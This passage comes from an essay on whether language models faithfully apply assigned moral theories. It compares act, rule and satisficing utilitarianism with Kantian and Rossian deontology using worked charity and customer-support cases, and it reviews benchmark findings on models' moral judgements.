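The last requirement is that the model follows the theory when it acts, as well as when it gives verdicts. Suppose a model correctly says that strict promise-keeping requires the charity to fund the library. The charity then gives it the same instructions and access to the bank account, and the model pays the clinic instead. Its verdict was correct, but it didn't follow the theory when it acted. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and argue that current models are much better at understanding them.

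Transfer matters most when the prompt tells the model to be a deontologist or a utilitarian, not just to state a theory's verdict. But the relevant facts can change when the model becomes the agent. A utilitarian system with access to the account would have to consider that it might have misread the figures and that the charity might stop trusting it with money. It could therefore act differently from its verdict on the director's choice and still follow the theory. Comparing the two cases is fair only if the researcher keeps such facts the same.

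### What existing tests measure

The survey by Snoswell and colleagues shows that the field has measured little of this. Nearly all the papers scored verdicts, and 52 of the 69 compared them with a reference answer, usually from crowd workers or experts. Twenty-eight checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Twenty-seven assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, often through people's impressions or basic checks for coherence. None investigated whether the justifications a model gave were the real basis of its verdicts. The few papers that tried to shift a model's moral outlook each measured the result differently.

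Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the papers presented short scenarios in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant facts. In their view, this does "99% of the work" for the model and tests it only on the rest. The figure is rhetorical, but describing the charity's problem as a conflict between a promise and a clinic does give the model the two facts that matter. The director might have had to find them in a year of emails, with the promise in one line of a thank-you letter.

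*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested the effect of this packaging. Six models and a group of ordinary people were asked to identify the relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Almost 600 assessors then compared pairs of responses. On 12 published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the people on any of the five tasks, and some did better. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the people at identifying the relevant features, and none did significantly better.

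The new scenarios were less tidy than the old ones and could not have been in any model's training data, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind the best current ones. Still, a high score on tidy cases is poor evidence that a model would identify the promise in the letter of thanks.

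### Is there anything to be faithful to?

Someone could object that fidelity has no standard at all, because philosophers dispute what each theory implies. The argument runs as follows.

1. A fidelity score requires a correct answer about what the theory implies in each case.
2. Philosophers who accept the theory disagree about what it implies.
3. Where they disagree, no answer is the correct one.
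4. A fidelity score therefore only measures agreement with whoever wrote the test.

The second premise is true of the broad families of theories. Utilitarians don't even agree that people must do the most good they can. Dietrich and List describe a version called satisficing utilitarianism, which permits any option that produces at least 0.8 times as much welfare as every alternative. If the clinic would produce 15 units of welfare and the library 13, ordinary act utilitarianism permits only the clinic, while the satisficing version permits both, so what utilitarianism implies here depends on the version.

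The third premise is weaker, because people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, such as a long sum. Some disagreements among utilitarians are about facts, like how far a broken promise damages trust, and the researcher can stipulate those facts. Others are about which version of the theory is best, and they disappear once the researcher names a version. The premise looks most plausible when a version is incomplete, like a Kantian theory that doesn't specify how to word the director's principle. In that case, there may be no fact about what the theory implies for the charity.

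The conclusion is also too strong, since the disputes don't extend to every case. Defenders and critics of act utilitarianism agree that it requires the surgeon in Transplant to kill the healthy patient. The critics use this as an argument against the theory.

A researcher can answer the objection by fixing one version of a theory and using only cases where its implications are undisputed. *MoReBench* does the first, grading answers against the versions it defines. This approach answers the objection but limits what a test can show.

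The score applies only to the chosen version of the theory. If the prompt says only "you are a utilitarian", it would be unfair to mark the model down for answering as a satisficing utilitarian. The researcher can instead use cases on which the theory's main versions agree, or accept the verdict of any main version and check that the model follows the same one in every case.

Undisputed cases also tend to be tidy. Transplant has a clear utilitarian answer because its author has excluded every effect except the deaths and the rescues. But when an author stipulates all the relevant facts, the model doesn't have to find them, which is what Snoswell and colleagues complain about. A researcher may therefore need tidy cases to check whether a model can derive a theory's verdict, and messy ones to check whether it can find the facts the verdict depends on.

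The reply is least helpful for virtue ethics. A theory can be treated as a function even if no one can write it as a formula, so the function could record what practically wise people would do. But the researcher would then have to identify those people and ask them. They would presumably all condemn torturing an animal for fun, but utilitarians and deontologists would too, which means that case wouldn't distinguish the theories. Tests of virtue ethics will have to depend more on the reasons a model gives and on whether it responds to the features of a situation that a virtuous person would notice.

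### Fidelity, correctness and popularity

A faithful answer can be morally wrong. Most people would find the act utilitarian verdict in Transplant appalling, and they may be right, but their objection is to the theory. A model that refuses to endorse the killing may be giving better moral advice while following the theory less faithfully. Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop scoring models against a moral "ground truth", because reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions. That argument doesn't rule out tests of fidelity, which need a correct answer only about what a stated version of a theory implies.

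Agreement with human raters is a separate measure. Kilov and colleagues compare it to predicting people's answers to arithmetic questions, where a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes. The second round of their experiment included responses from professional moral philosophers, and the assessors rated these no better than ordinary people's responses on any of the five tasks. The philosophers' responses may really have been no better. But if they were better, the assessors didn't notice, and similar assessors might also fail to notice whether a model had applied a theory correctly.

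Agreeing with people is sometimes a sign that a model is not following its assigned theory. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared how far people and models changed their judgements when researchers added details to a scenario. One scenario was about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people shifted moderately towards a different answer, while some models reversed their preference completely. The paper calls such behaviour "hyper-utilitarian" and treats it as a departure from human judgement. But for a model told to follow act utilitarianism, a complete reversal would be correct if preventing that harm made the other option better overall.

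## Utilitarianism: what "the greatest good for the greatest number" leaves out

The usual one-sentence summary of utilitarianism, "the greatest good for the greatest number", omits most of the theory and misstates the rest. Huang and colleagues used almost those words in their utilitarian prompt, and OpenStax's *Utilitarianism*, part of a business ethics textbook, has the phrase in its title.

### The parts of the theory

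In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) divide utilitarianism into three claims. Consequentialism is the claim that people should choose acts by the states of affairs they lead to. Welfarism is the claim that the value of a state of affairs depends only on people's welfare. Sum-ranking is the claim that people should compare states of affairs by adding up everyone's welfare in each.

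Most versions also include maximising, so the right act is the one with the highest total, not just any good act. Whether Bentham maximised is disputed. According to *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism* (Gustafsson, 2018), many readers think he counted an act as right if it produced more pleasure than pain. Gustafsson argues that Bentham did maximise, by comparing the results of doing an act with the results of not doing it.

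Simply adding up welfare already gives everyone equal weight, since a unit of welfare adds the same amount whoever receives it. Equal weight does not require an equal distribution of welfare, though the two are easy to confuse. Broome points out in *Modern utilitarianism* that if the highest total comes from making a few people very well off and leaving others miserable, utilitarians have to recommend that.

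Many people would rather give extra weight to those who are worst off. Broome describes a modified theory, the priority view, which does so. If *g*₁, *g*₂, … are different people's welfare levels, a utilitarian measures the goodness of a situation as *g*₁ + *g*₂ + …, while the priority view uses *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + …, where *f* rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. Suppose *f* is the square root, and a charity can raise either a patient's welfare from 1 to 4 or a pupil's from 16 to 22. A utilitarian would help the pupil, who gains 6 units compared with the patient's 3. On the priority view, the patient's gain is worth 1 and the pupil's about 0.7, so the charity should help the patient. A model that recommends maximising welfare "with priority for the most vulnerable" is therefore applying a different theory from utilitarianism, even if its recommendation sounds utilitarian.

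Sen and Williams object that utilitarianism discards too much information. Welfarism reduces each person to a number, and addition then merges the numbers, so the total doesn't show who had what. They compare the individual in this sum to a single petrol tank in an analysis of national petrol consumption. In the case of the charity that promised a donor a library, utilitarianism ignores both the promise and the donor's generosity unless they affect someone's welfare.

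### Two goals in one slogan

Suppose a charity can afford one of two programmes. One would give one unit of welfare to each of 60 people, a total of 60, and the other ten units to each of 10 people, a total of 100. The first benefits the greatest number and the second produces the greatest good, so the charity can't follow both halves of the slogan. A utilitarian would choose the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* also calls the slogan misleading, because an act can make most people happier and still lower the total if a minority loses much more than the majority gains.

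Bentham did not use the phrase consistently. According to Burns's *Happiness and Utility*, he called it a "fundamental axiom" in 1776, having probably found it in an English translation of the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria. It then largely disappeared from his published work for over forty years, and it doesn't occur in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, a major statement of the theory. In 1822 Bentham wrote that governments should aim to make everyone as happy as possible, and should put the greatest number first only "in case of competition". Read literally, that still favours the 60 people, because the two groups are competing for the same money.

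In *On the greatest happiness for the greatest number*, Edward rejects a 1925 charge that the slogan sets two inconsistent ends, but still considers it misleading at best. A sympathetic reader can take "for the greatest number" as a reminder to count everybody. A language model may well do the same, since its training text probably includes better statements of the theory. In that case, the model's training has corrected the prompt. A developer can avoid the problem by writing "the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally".

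### The charity's sums

The better sentence still doesn't settle what the charity should do. Suppose the library would produce 100 units of welfare and the clinic 160. If anyone discovered that the charity had broken its promise, the damage to trust and future giving would reduce welfare by 400 units. When the chance of discovery is *p*, diverting the gift to the clinic has an expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) of 160 − 400*p*.

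| Chance of discovery | Build the library | Divert the gift to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 140 |
| 15% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 |

Diverting the gift is better if the chance of discovery is 5% and worse if it is 20%. The verdict switches at 15%, which is the clinic's advantage divided by the loss from discovery (60 ÷ 400). If the loss were 1,200, the verdict would switch at 5%.

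A prompt that only states the theory does not include any of these numbers. Two models could follow it equally well but estimate the risk differently and give opposite advice. A researcher who saw only the recommendation to build the library could not tell whether the model had estimated a 20% risk or had ignored the prompt and treated promises as binding.

The model also has to identify the options. Suppose the charity loses nothing by asking the donor to agree to the change, and will build the library if the donor refuses. If the chance of agreement is *q*, asking has an expected value of 100 + 60*q*. Even when the risk of discovery is only 5%, asking is better than secretly diverting the gift whenever the donor is more than two-thirds likely to agree. A model that compared only the library and the clinic could calculate both values correctly and still miss the best option.

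### Which utilitarianism?

These sums also depend on a particular version of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims about right action and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a philosopher can keep some and drop others. A prompt would have to specify at least whether to judge acts or rules, whether to count actual or expected results, whether to maximise total or average welfare, and what welfare is. Two options for each of the first three choices and three common accounts of welfare already give 24 versions.

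An act utilitarian judges the director's decision about this gift by its own consequences, whereas a rule utilitarian judges it by the rules that would do the most good. Broome illustrates the appeal of rule utilitarianism with promises, which are useful only because people can rely on them. If a charity breaks its promises about 20 gifts, with a 5% risk of discovery each time, the chance that somebody discovers at least one broken promise is 64%. If charities generally behaved this way, donors would come to expect it. A rule utilitarian would therefore probably tell the director to build the library even where the table favours the clinic. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, objects that rule utilitarianism could require someone to follow the best set of rules when other people don't, even if the results were disastrous.

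The choice between actual and expected results matters most after the event. Suppose the director diverts the gift at a 5% risk and a journalist finds out. The decision was right by its expected value but wrong by its actual result, which is 160 − 400 = −240. A model giving advice beforehand has to rely on estimates under either version of utilitarianism, but a model judging a past decision could reach either verdict, depending on the version.

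Total and average welfare always rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, but they can differ when a decision affects how many people will exist. Suppose the clinic offers fertility treatment, which adds 10 people with 5 units of welfare each to a population of 100 with 10 units each. Total welfare rises from 1,000 to 1,050, while the average falls from 10 to about 9.5. Broome argues that neither measure captures the concern for making people better off, because both can favour adding people when this benefits no one who already exists.

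Accounts of welfare mostly divide into those based on pleasure, those based on satisfied preferences and those that list several goods. Someone who chooses preferences must also decide which ones count. Sen and Williams discuss the economist John Harsanyi, who counted the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned carefully, and excluded those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. If the donor wanted the library partly to humiliate a rival, Harsanyi would leave that satisfaction out of the sum, while a simpler preference utilitarian would include it. Some philosophers who list several goods include knowledge, or treat false belief as bad in itself. For them, secretly diverting the gift does some harm even if the donor never finds out and nobody suffers, because it leaves the donor with a false belief.

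### A standard of rightness and a method of deciding

A developer could settle all these questions and still not know how a utilitarian adviser should reason. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. Critics had argued that act utilitarianism is self-defeating in practice. They said that someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has in effect chosen to leave him. They also argued that because calculating is itself an act, a consistent utilitarian would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on.

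Bales replied that these arguments count only against the method of weighing consequences case by case. The right act could still be the one with the best results, even if people who try to work out the results each time usually do badly.

The philosopher Richard Brandt had offered a harder case, about a Frenchman in wartime England. The government asks everyone to save fuel by keeping their rooms at no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly everyone will comply and that a few warm rooms won't affect the war, so he heats his to 70°F. If everyone reasoned like this, the country would lose the war. Bales accepts that this is a serious problem for the Frenchman's method. But the standard of rightness doesn't imply that everyone would be acting rightly if they all turned up the heating, because the extra fuel would then do harm.

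Railton describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living in whatever way has the best results, but not to calculating the results of every choice. In his example, Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and normally see each other every other week. When Linda seems low, Juan makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton thinks Juan acts wrongly on this occasion but may still have the character he ought to have. If he were less devoted to Linda, he might become more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his life.

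The philosopher R. M. Hare separated two levels of moral thinking. As Sen and Williams explain his view, people ordinarily follow simple principles they learned as children and feel strongly about, but in calmer moments they can use utilitarian reasoning to examine those principles and choose between them. Sen and Williams doubt that anyone can keep the levels apart for long, because it is hard to hold a principle with conviction while regarding it as a useful device. Similarly, if a prompt explained that a rule about keeping promises existed only to raise welfare, a model might abandon the rule as soon as a user described a tempting exception.

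The term "indirect utilitarianism" can mislead anyone writing such a prompt, because it has two meanings. Eggleston's *Act utilitarianism* (2014) uses it for views like Hare's and Railton's, while Broome uses it for rule utilitarianism and its relatives. The two groups of views may recommend the same habits, but they differ on whether an act that comes from a good habit is always right. Railton says Juan's trip was wrong, but a utilitarian who judged acts by the character they came from would say it was right.

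An AI adviser could have good utilitarian reasons not to calculate. Suppose many directors estimate a 5% chance of discovery. Half are right, but the others face a 30% chance. Diverting the gift is worth 140 when the estimate is right and 40 when it is wrong, an average of 90. Building the library is worth 100. An adviser who can't tell the two groups apart will do more good by telling every director to keep the promise than by putting each director's estimate into the formula. Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* defends the general conclusion that consequentialists should prescribe making decisions mainly by rules.

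Visible calculation is therefore weak evidence that a model is following utilitarianism. A model might fill its answer with invented numbers because it associates the word "utilitarian" with sums, while a more faithful one might recommend keeping the promise and explain that estimates like the director's are usually too optimistic. Calculation is better evidence when the prompt requires it. *MoReBench*'s utilitarian definition includes an instruction to estimate the likely effects of each option, so a model given that definition departs from it if it makes no estimates.

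### Whether anyone could test this

If a utilitarian can keep promises, favour a spouse and refuse to calculate, a sceptic may wonder what would count as failing to be one. Almost any answer from a model could come with the explanation that it does the most good in the long run.

Railton considers a related complaint, that the view is too vague to guide anyone. He replies that the standard of right action is perfectly definite, and that we need evidence to find out which ways of deciding best meet it. He also describes a condition that a sophisticated consequentialist tries to satisfy, using the example of Juan, who doesn't usually act for the sake of doing what is right but would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

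A researcher can turn both points into tests. In one test, the researcher stipulates that the chance of discovery is 5%, that the library and the clinic are the only options and that the decision has no further effects, then asks separately which act is right and what habit the charity should have. An act utilitarian can recommend a habit of keeping promises but has to say that diverting this gift is right. Someone who thinks the promise is binding would say that diverting it is wrong, as would a rule utilitarian if the best rules require the charity to keep its word.

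The researcher can also stipulate that charities which keep every promise do less good over the years than charities which make exceptions. Both kinds of utilitarian should then stop recommending strict promise-keeping, while someone who values promises for their own sake should keep recommending it. A model that still defended strict promise-keeping as the best way to promote welfare would be contradicting the facts of the case.

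The theory can therefore be tested, but only with cases that give much more detail than the usual short dilemma. Unless a case includes information about which habits work, a researcher can't tell whether a refusal to calculate was faithful to the theory. A single failure is also weak evidence of unfaithfulness, since Railton admits that even committed sophisticated consequentialists won't always meet the condition.

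### Impartial concern and willingness to harm

Utilitarians ask people to care about strangers as much as about friends, which many admire, and to harm one person when that produces enough good for others, which many find repellent. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' attitudes to these two demands separately.

They used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists designed for people. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Five statements are about impartial beneficence, or concern for everyone's good even when it requires personal sacrifice. One is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when effective causes could use it. The other four are about instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

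The researchers gave the statements to 15 models without assigning them a moral theory. An early check had shown that GPT-3.5's answers depended on how the instructions presented the rating scale, so the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They presented each statement ten times with each version, which produced 540 answers per model, and averaged the results. They discarded 5 of the 30 averages because the models' answers varied too much. For comparison, they used an earlier sample of 282 people. The table shows the averages for those people and six of the models.

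| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence, a combination that matches neither ordinary people nor any established moral theory. The evidence about harm is fairly clear, since ten of the eleven usable model averages were below the human average. The evidence about beneficence is more mixed. Eleven of fourteen model averages were above the human average, but small models had most of the highest scores, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all below the neutral midpoint.

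To check that the results didn't depend on nine particular statements, the researchers had GPT-4 write 110 more. Three experts in utilitarianism rated them, and after corrections 90 remained. Nine of the models answered the new statements, and in 17 of 18 comparisons a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than one point from the original average.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the averages are a poor guide to current models. The two scores are still worth keeping separate, because a single score could hide what changed when a researcher told a model to be a utilitarian. The score could rise because the model endorsed giving to charity more strongly, even if it rejected instrumental harm as firmly as before.

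But high scores on both scales wouldn't show that a model was following utilitarianism. One statement on the scales is that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. An act utilitarian can't agree or disagree without knowing how much harm and how much help are involved, because breaking one person's arm to spare several people a mild headache would lower total welfare. Like the slogan, the statement uses the number of people helped in place of total welfare.

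Another statement is that people should care about everyone equally and not favour those close to them. Broome points out that a utilitarian may want people to be partial to their loved ones, because a coolly impartial world would be less happy, so a faithful utilitarian could reject the statement. Some of the newer statements have the opposite problem, in that people who aren't utilitarians could accept them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reuses the 90 statements to measure how similar two models are, includes the statement that it is "morally praiseworthy" to give away a substantial part of one's income even if one's family must forgo modest comforts. Many deontologists would agree, since they can praise a sacrifice without thinking it is a duty.

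## Deontology: why following rules is not the same as doing one's duty

Suppose a broadband company has a written policy that support staff must quote an £80 cancellation fee to anyone who wants to leave, although no such fee exists. The company puts an AI system on its support line and gives it Wang and colleagues' deontological module, which requires it to adhere to established policies "regardless of outcomes". If a customer asks what it costs to leave, a system that follows its instructions will answer £80.

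Almost any deontologist would call that answer wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontology is concerned with moral norms, but short summaries of the theory often omit the word "moral". Huang and colleagues wrote only "norms" in their prompt. Nokhiz and colleagues do mention moral norms, but they also describe deontology as judging actions by "a set of well-established rules". A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), uses the phrase "duties, rules, or rights". The fee policy is a rule, and may be a well-established one, so following it could count as deontology under these descriptions.

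Immanuel Kant, whose theory is the best-known form of deontology, distinguished two kinds of requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a hypothetical imperative applies to people only because they have committed themselves to some goal, while a categorical imperative applies to them whatever their goals are. The instruction "Quote the fee" applies to support workers only because they want to keep their jobs, but the duty not to cheat the customer applies even to a worker who is about to resign.

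Company policies can still matter morally. Someone who takes a job agrees to follow reasonable instructions, so a deontologist can think it wrong to ignore a 30-day limit on refunds just because a customer is likeable. But the duty to follow policy comes from that agreement, and agreeing to deceive customers doesn't make it right to deceive them. In most ordinary office work, doing one's duty and following policy require the same action, but in the case of the fee policy they don't.

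### Kant's test

Kant thought that all moral duties come from one categorical imperative, which he stated in several ways. The universal law formula requires people to act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person is acting on. Many philosophers treat the formula as a procedure with four steps:

1. State the maxim in the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E".
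2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts this way in those circumstances, as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether acting on the maxim is even conceivable in that world. If it isn't, there is a contradiction in conception.
4. If it is conceivable, ask whether a rational person could will to act on the maxim in that world. If not, there is a contradiction in the will.

Kant's main example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow the money.

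Philosophers disagree about what the contradiction is. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) compares three accounts. On the logical account, the practice of promising would die out, so the man is imagining a world in which he makes a promise and promises don't exist. This account can't explain why murder is wrong, because killing stays possible however many people do it. On the teleological account, the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose, such as the purpose of promises in creating trust. But the man may not care about that purpose.

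Korsgaard defends the practical account, on which the contradiction is that the action would no longer achieve the agent's purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. For example, if everyone got jobs by murdering their rivals, someone who got a job this way couldn't keep it, because the next person who wanted it would murder him. Korsgaard admits that the account has trouble with killing for revenge, since the killer would still get revenge if every vengeful person did the same. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant’s Formula of Universal Law*, disputes the standard reading that all three accounts share and emphasizes Kant's phrase "at the same time".

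None of these accounts rests on bad consequences, though people often think the test does. John Stuart Mill complained that Kant shows only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone behaving immorally. Korsgaard replies that this reading would make Kant a rule utilitarian and leave the word "contradiction" with no meaning. If a model is prompted with Kantian ethics and its answer is that lying is wrong because society would collapse if everyone lied, the verdict may be right, but the reason is the one Mill attributed to Kant, not Kant's own.

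The last step of the procedure tests for a contradiction in the will. A world in which nobody ever helps anyone is conceivable, but a rational person can't will it, because everyone needs other people's help to achieve their own ends. This kind of contradiction gives an imperfect duty, which requires people to adopt an end and pursue it sometimes and to some extent, whereas a contradiction in conception gives a perfect duty, which rules out acting on the maxim at all. Kant's imperfect duties include developing one's talents and contributing to other people's happiness. Nobody can carry out the second "regardless of outcomes", since other people's happiness is an outcome.

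### People as more than means

Kant's humanity formula requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The formula still allows people to use one another. A passenger uses a taxi driver, for example, but also respects the driver's power to choose by paying a price the driver has agreed to.

In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) turns the formula into a test of whether the other person could assent to what is being done. People can assent only if they know what is going on and have some power over it, so an action can fail the test even if they wouldn't mind it. A thief who steals something the owner was planning to give him still uses the owner as a mere means, because the owner had no chance to choose.

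The broadband policy fails this test. The false fee works only on customers who don't know that it is false, so no customer can agree to it, even a rich one who wouldn't miss the £80. A researcher can look for this reason in a model's answer. A model that objects only because customers might complain hasn't given a Kantian objection.

Nokhiz and colleagues expect a deontologist to use "cold reasoning", detached from emotion. Kant did want duties to hold regardless of what people feel, but his humanity formula also governs attitudes. Korsgaard points out that Kant's duties of respect rule out mockery and contempt, and require people to assume that someone who seems mistaken has reasons worth looking for. An answer can therefore be considerate towards the customer and still be good deontology.

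### Describing what the charity is doing

In the case of the charity that promised a donor a library, the result of the universal law test depends on how the model words the director's maxim.

| Director's maxim | If every charity acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move money to where it will do the most good | Charities could still do this | Passes |
| Break a promise to a donor, in order to do more good, when the donor is unlikely to find out | Donors would stop believing such promises, and there would be no gifts to divert | Fails |
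| Do the same, but only if the charity was founded on 3 May | Too few charities would be involved to affect donors' trust | Passes |

All three maxims fit the same payment to the clinic. Even the result for the second maxim depends on the assumption that donors would stop giving, and some might continue and treat their stated wishes as suggestions.

The last maxim illustrates the tailoring objection, that people can make almost any action pass the test by adding enough detail to the maxim. Kantians reply that a maxim is the principle the agent really acts on, and the date of the charity's foundation plays no part in the director's thinking. The promise does, because it is the reason for keeping the payment secret, so a maxim that leaves it out is also inaccurate. This is a good reply for a director examining their own motives, but a model has only a short description of the case and could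 easily choose its verdict first, then word the maxim to suit. A researcher can prevent that by supplying the maxim, but then the model skips the hardest step, which is identifying the maxim.

The humanity formula gives a steadier answer. The donor gave the money for a library and can't assent to a clinic without hearing about it, so the director must either build the library or ask the donor. Helping the patients is an imperfect duty, and Korsgaard says imperfect duties always come second to perfect ones. Unlike a utilitarian, a Kantian would not consider secretly diverting the gift, however much good the clinic would do.

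### Deontologists who count outcomes

Other deontologists do let the amount of good affect the verdict. W. D. Ross's list of duties, which informed MedEthEx, includes doing good as well as keeping promises. Ross called them prima facie duties, because a stronger one can outweigh any of them. He imagined a case where keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001. He thought breaking it for one extra unit would be wrong, but that a much larger difference could justify it. A follower of Ross could therefore tell the charity to build the library if the clinic would do only slightly more good, but to fund the clinic if it would save hundreds of lives.

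Threshold deontologists accept what Rawling's *Deontology* calls threshold constraints, which prohibit certain kinds of acts only up to a certain threshold. If the threshold for killing an innocent person were 1,000 lives, it would be wrong to kill one to save 999 and could be permissible to kill one to save 1,000. Critics find it hard to see why one more life should matter so much, but many people find it harder to accept that no disaster could justify breaking a rule.

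The difference affects how researchers should interpret a change of verdict. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) found that when a deontological prompt gave a list of rules, the model's answers conflicted with its explanations 14% of the time. The paper attributes this to the model switching to consequentialist reasoning when the stakes were high. A threshold deontologist would also switch, but would acknowledge it in the explanation. The switch is therefore a failure only under strict deontology, while an explanation that conflicts with the answer is a failure under both versions.

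A list of prohibitions also leaves out the permission to pursue one's own projects instead of doing the most good. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's bibliography, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that such permissions are defensible but constraints on doing harm are not. A model told only to follow rules regardless of outcomes has no guidance about acts that are allowed but not required.

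Many deontologists treat harm that someone intends differently from harm that someone merely foresees. Under the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, it is wrong to intend an evil even as a means to something good, but good results can sometimes justify an act that has an evil side effect. In the trolley problem, a bystander who diverts the trolley away from five people foresees that it will kill one person on the other track, but the five would still be saved if that person escaped. The surgeon in Transplant needs the healthy patient's organs, and so intends the patient's death as a means to saving others.

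Other deontologists focus on what people do rather than what they intend. Holding a baby's head under water is killing it, while not lifting a baby out of a puddle is failing to save it, which may also be very wrong, but for a different reason. Some of these deontologists add that diverting an existing threat is not as bad as creating a new one. For deontologists who would divert the trolley, the number of lives at stake does matter, although *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the deontologist in the trolley case a duty that "no calculation of lives can override".

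### Breaking a rule to prevent five violations

A strict constraint on killing forbids killing one person even to prevent five killings by other people. Someone could instead treat rule violations as bad outcomes and try to minimize their total number. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a view of this kind a "utilitarianism of rights", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as consequentialist, although it is entirely about rules.

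The table gives the verdicts of three theories, assuming that the acts have no other effects.

| Case | Act utilitarianism | As few killings as possible | Constraint on killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one person saves five from organ failure | Kill | Don't kill | Don't kill |
| Killing one person stops someone else killing five | Kill | Kill | Don't kill |

Transplant, the usual test case, doesn't distinguish a deontologist from someone who minimises killings. The five patients would die of disease rather than be killed, so both would refuse to kill one person to save them. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs the case in the bottom row.

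Promises would be a better subject for such a test than killing, which developers train models not to endorse. Suppose the charity's director could spend the library money on a court case that would stop five other charities from breaking promises to their donors. A director trying to minimise broken promises would pay for the court case, while one who accepted a constraint against breaking promises would build the library. The deontological module by Wang and colleagues could support either choice, because it requires the agent both to adhere to rules and to make "rigorous rule enforcement" a primary principle.

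Critics find constraints paradoxical, because if killing is so terrible, it seems odd to let five killings happen to avoid committing one. One answer is that each person is responsible above all for their own actions, though critics regard this as an unattractive concern with keeping one's own hands clean. Another is that the victim has a right not to be used, even to prevent other murders. A model can use either argument to reach the verdict in the bottom row, but citing a rule against killing isn't enough, because someone who aims to minimise killings also accepts that rule.

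### The murderer at the door

A notorious case in Kant's ethics shows how hard it can be to say what a theory implies, even when it is named. A murderer asks where your friend is hiding. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant accused Kant of thinking it a crime to lie in reply, and Kant published an essay accepting that conclusion.

Korsgaard argues that the universal law formula permits lying to the murderer. A murderer who goes about asking questions presumably hides his purpose and assumes that you don't know it. The lie would therefore work even if everyone always lied to murderers, because he wouldn't realise that you knew he was one. The same argument permits lying to a philanthropist who looks for people who deserve money by pretending to carry out a survey. Korsgaard accepts this, but thinks there is no good reason to tell that lie, whereas self-respect and the duty to help others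 both favour lying to the murderer.

The humanity formula forbids both lies, since a lie works only when the other person doesn't know it is a lie. Korsgaard concludes that this formula describes an ideal for people who treat one another well, and that Kantians need special principles for dealing with evil. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* rejects the first half of her argument, holding that the universal law formula also forbids the lie.

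Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, objects that in traditional versions of the story the murderer arrives openly, waving a weapon. He hides nothing, so Korsgaard's argument doesn't apply, and it would be strange if people could lie only to dishonest murderers. Staying silent doesn't solve the problem either, because the murderer threatens to kill anyone who refuses to answer.

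Timmermann also argues that Kant changed his mind. In lectures in the 1770s Kant allowed false statements in some extreme cases, but by the 1790s he held that truthfulness was an absolute duty to oneself. The 1797 essay relies on neither view. Timmermann reads it as philosophy of law and calls its argument that lying threatens the possibility of contracts "woefully inadequate". *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door... One More Time* (Varden, 2010) agrees that the essay is about law but is more sympathetic to it. Varden argues that the liar doesn't wrong the murderer, who has no right to the information, but does wrong people in general by undermining the trust that lawful dealings depend on.

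A test that marks "tell the truth" as the Kantian answer therefore measures agreement with one essay. The answer that Kant would refuse to lie is historically correct. But if the prompt tells the model to apply Kant's theory, either answer is defensible, and a researcher would have to judge the argument and check whether the murderer in the case was hiding his purpose.

### Kant's theory as a program

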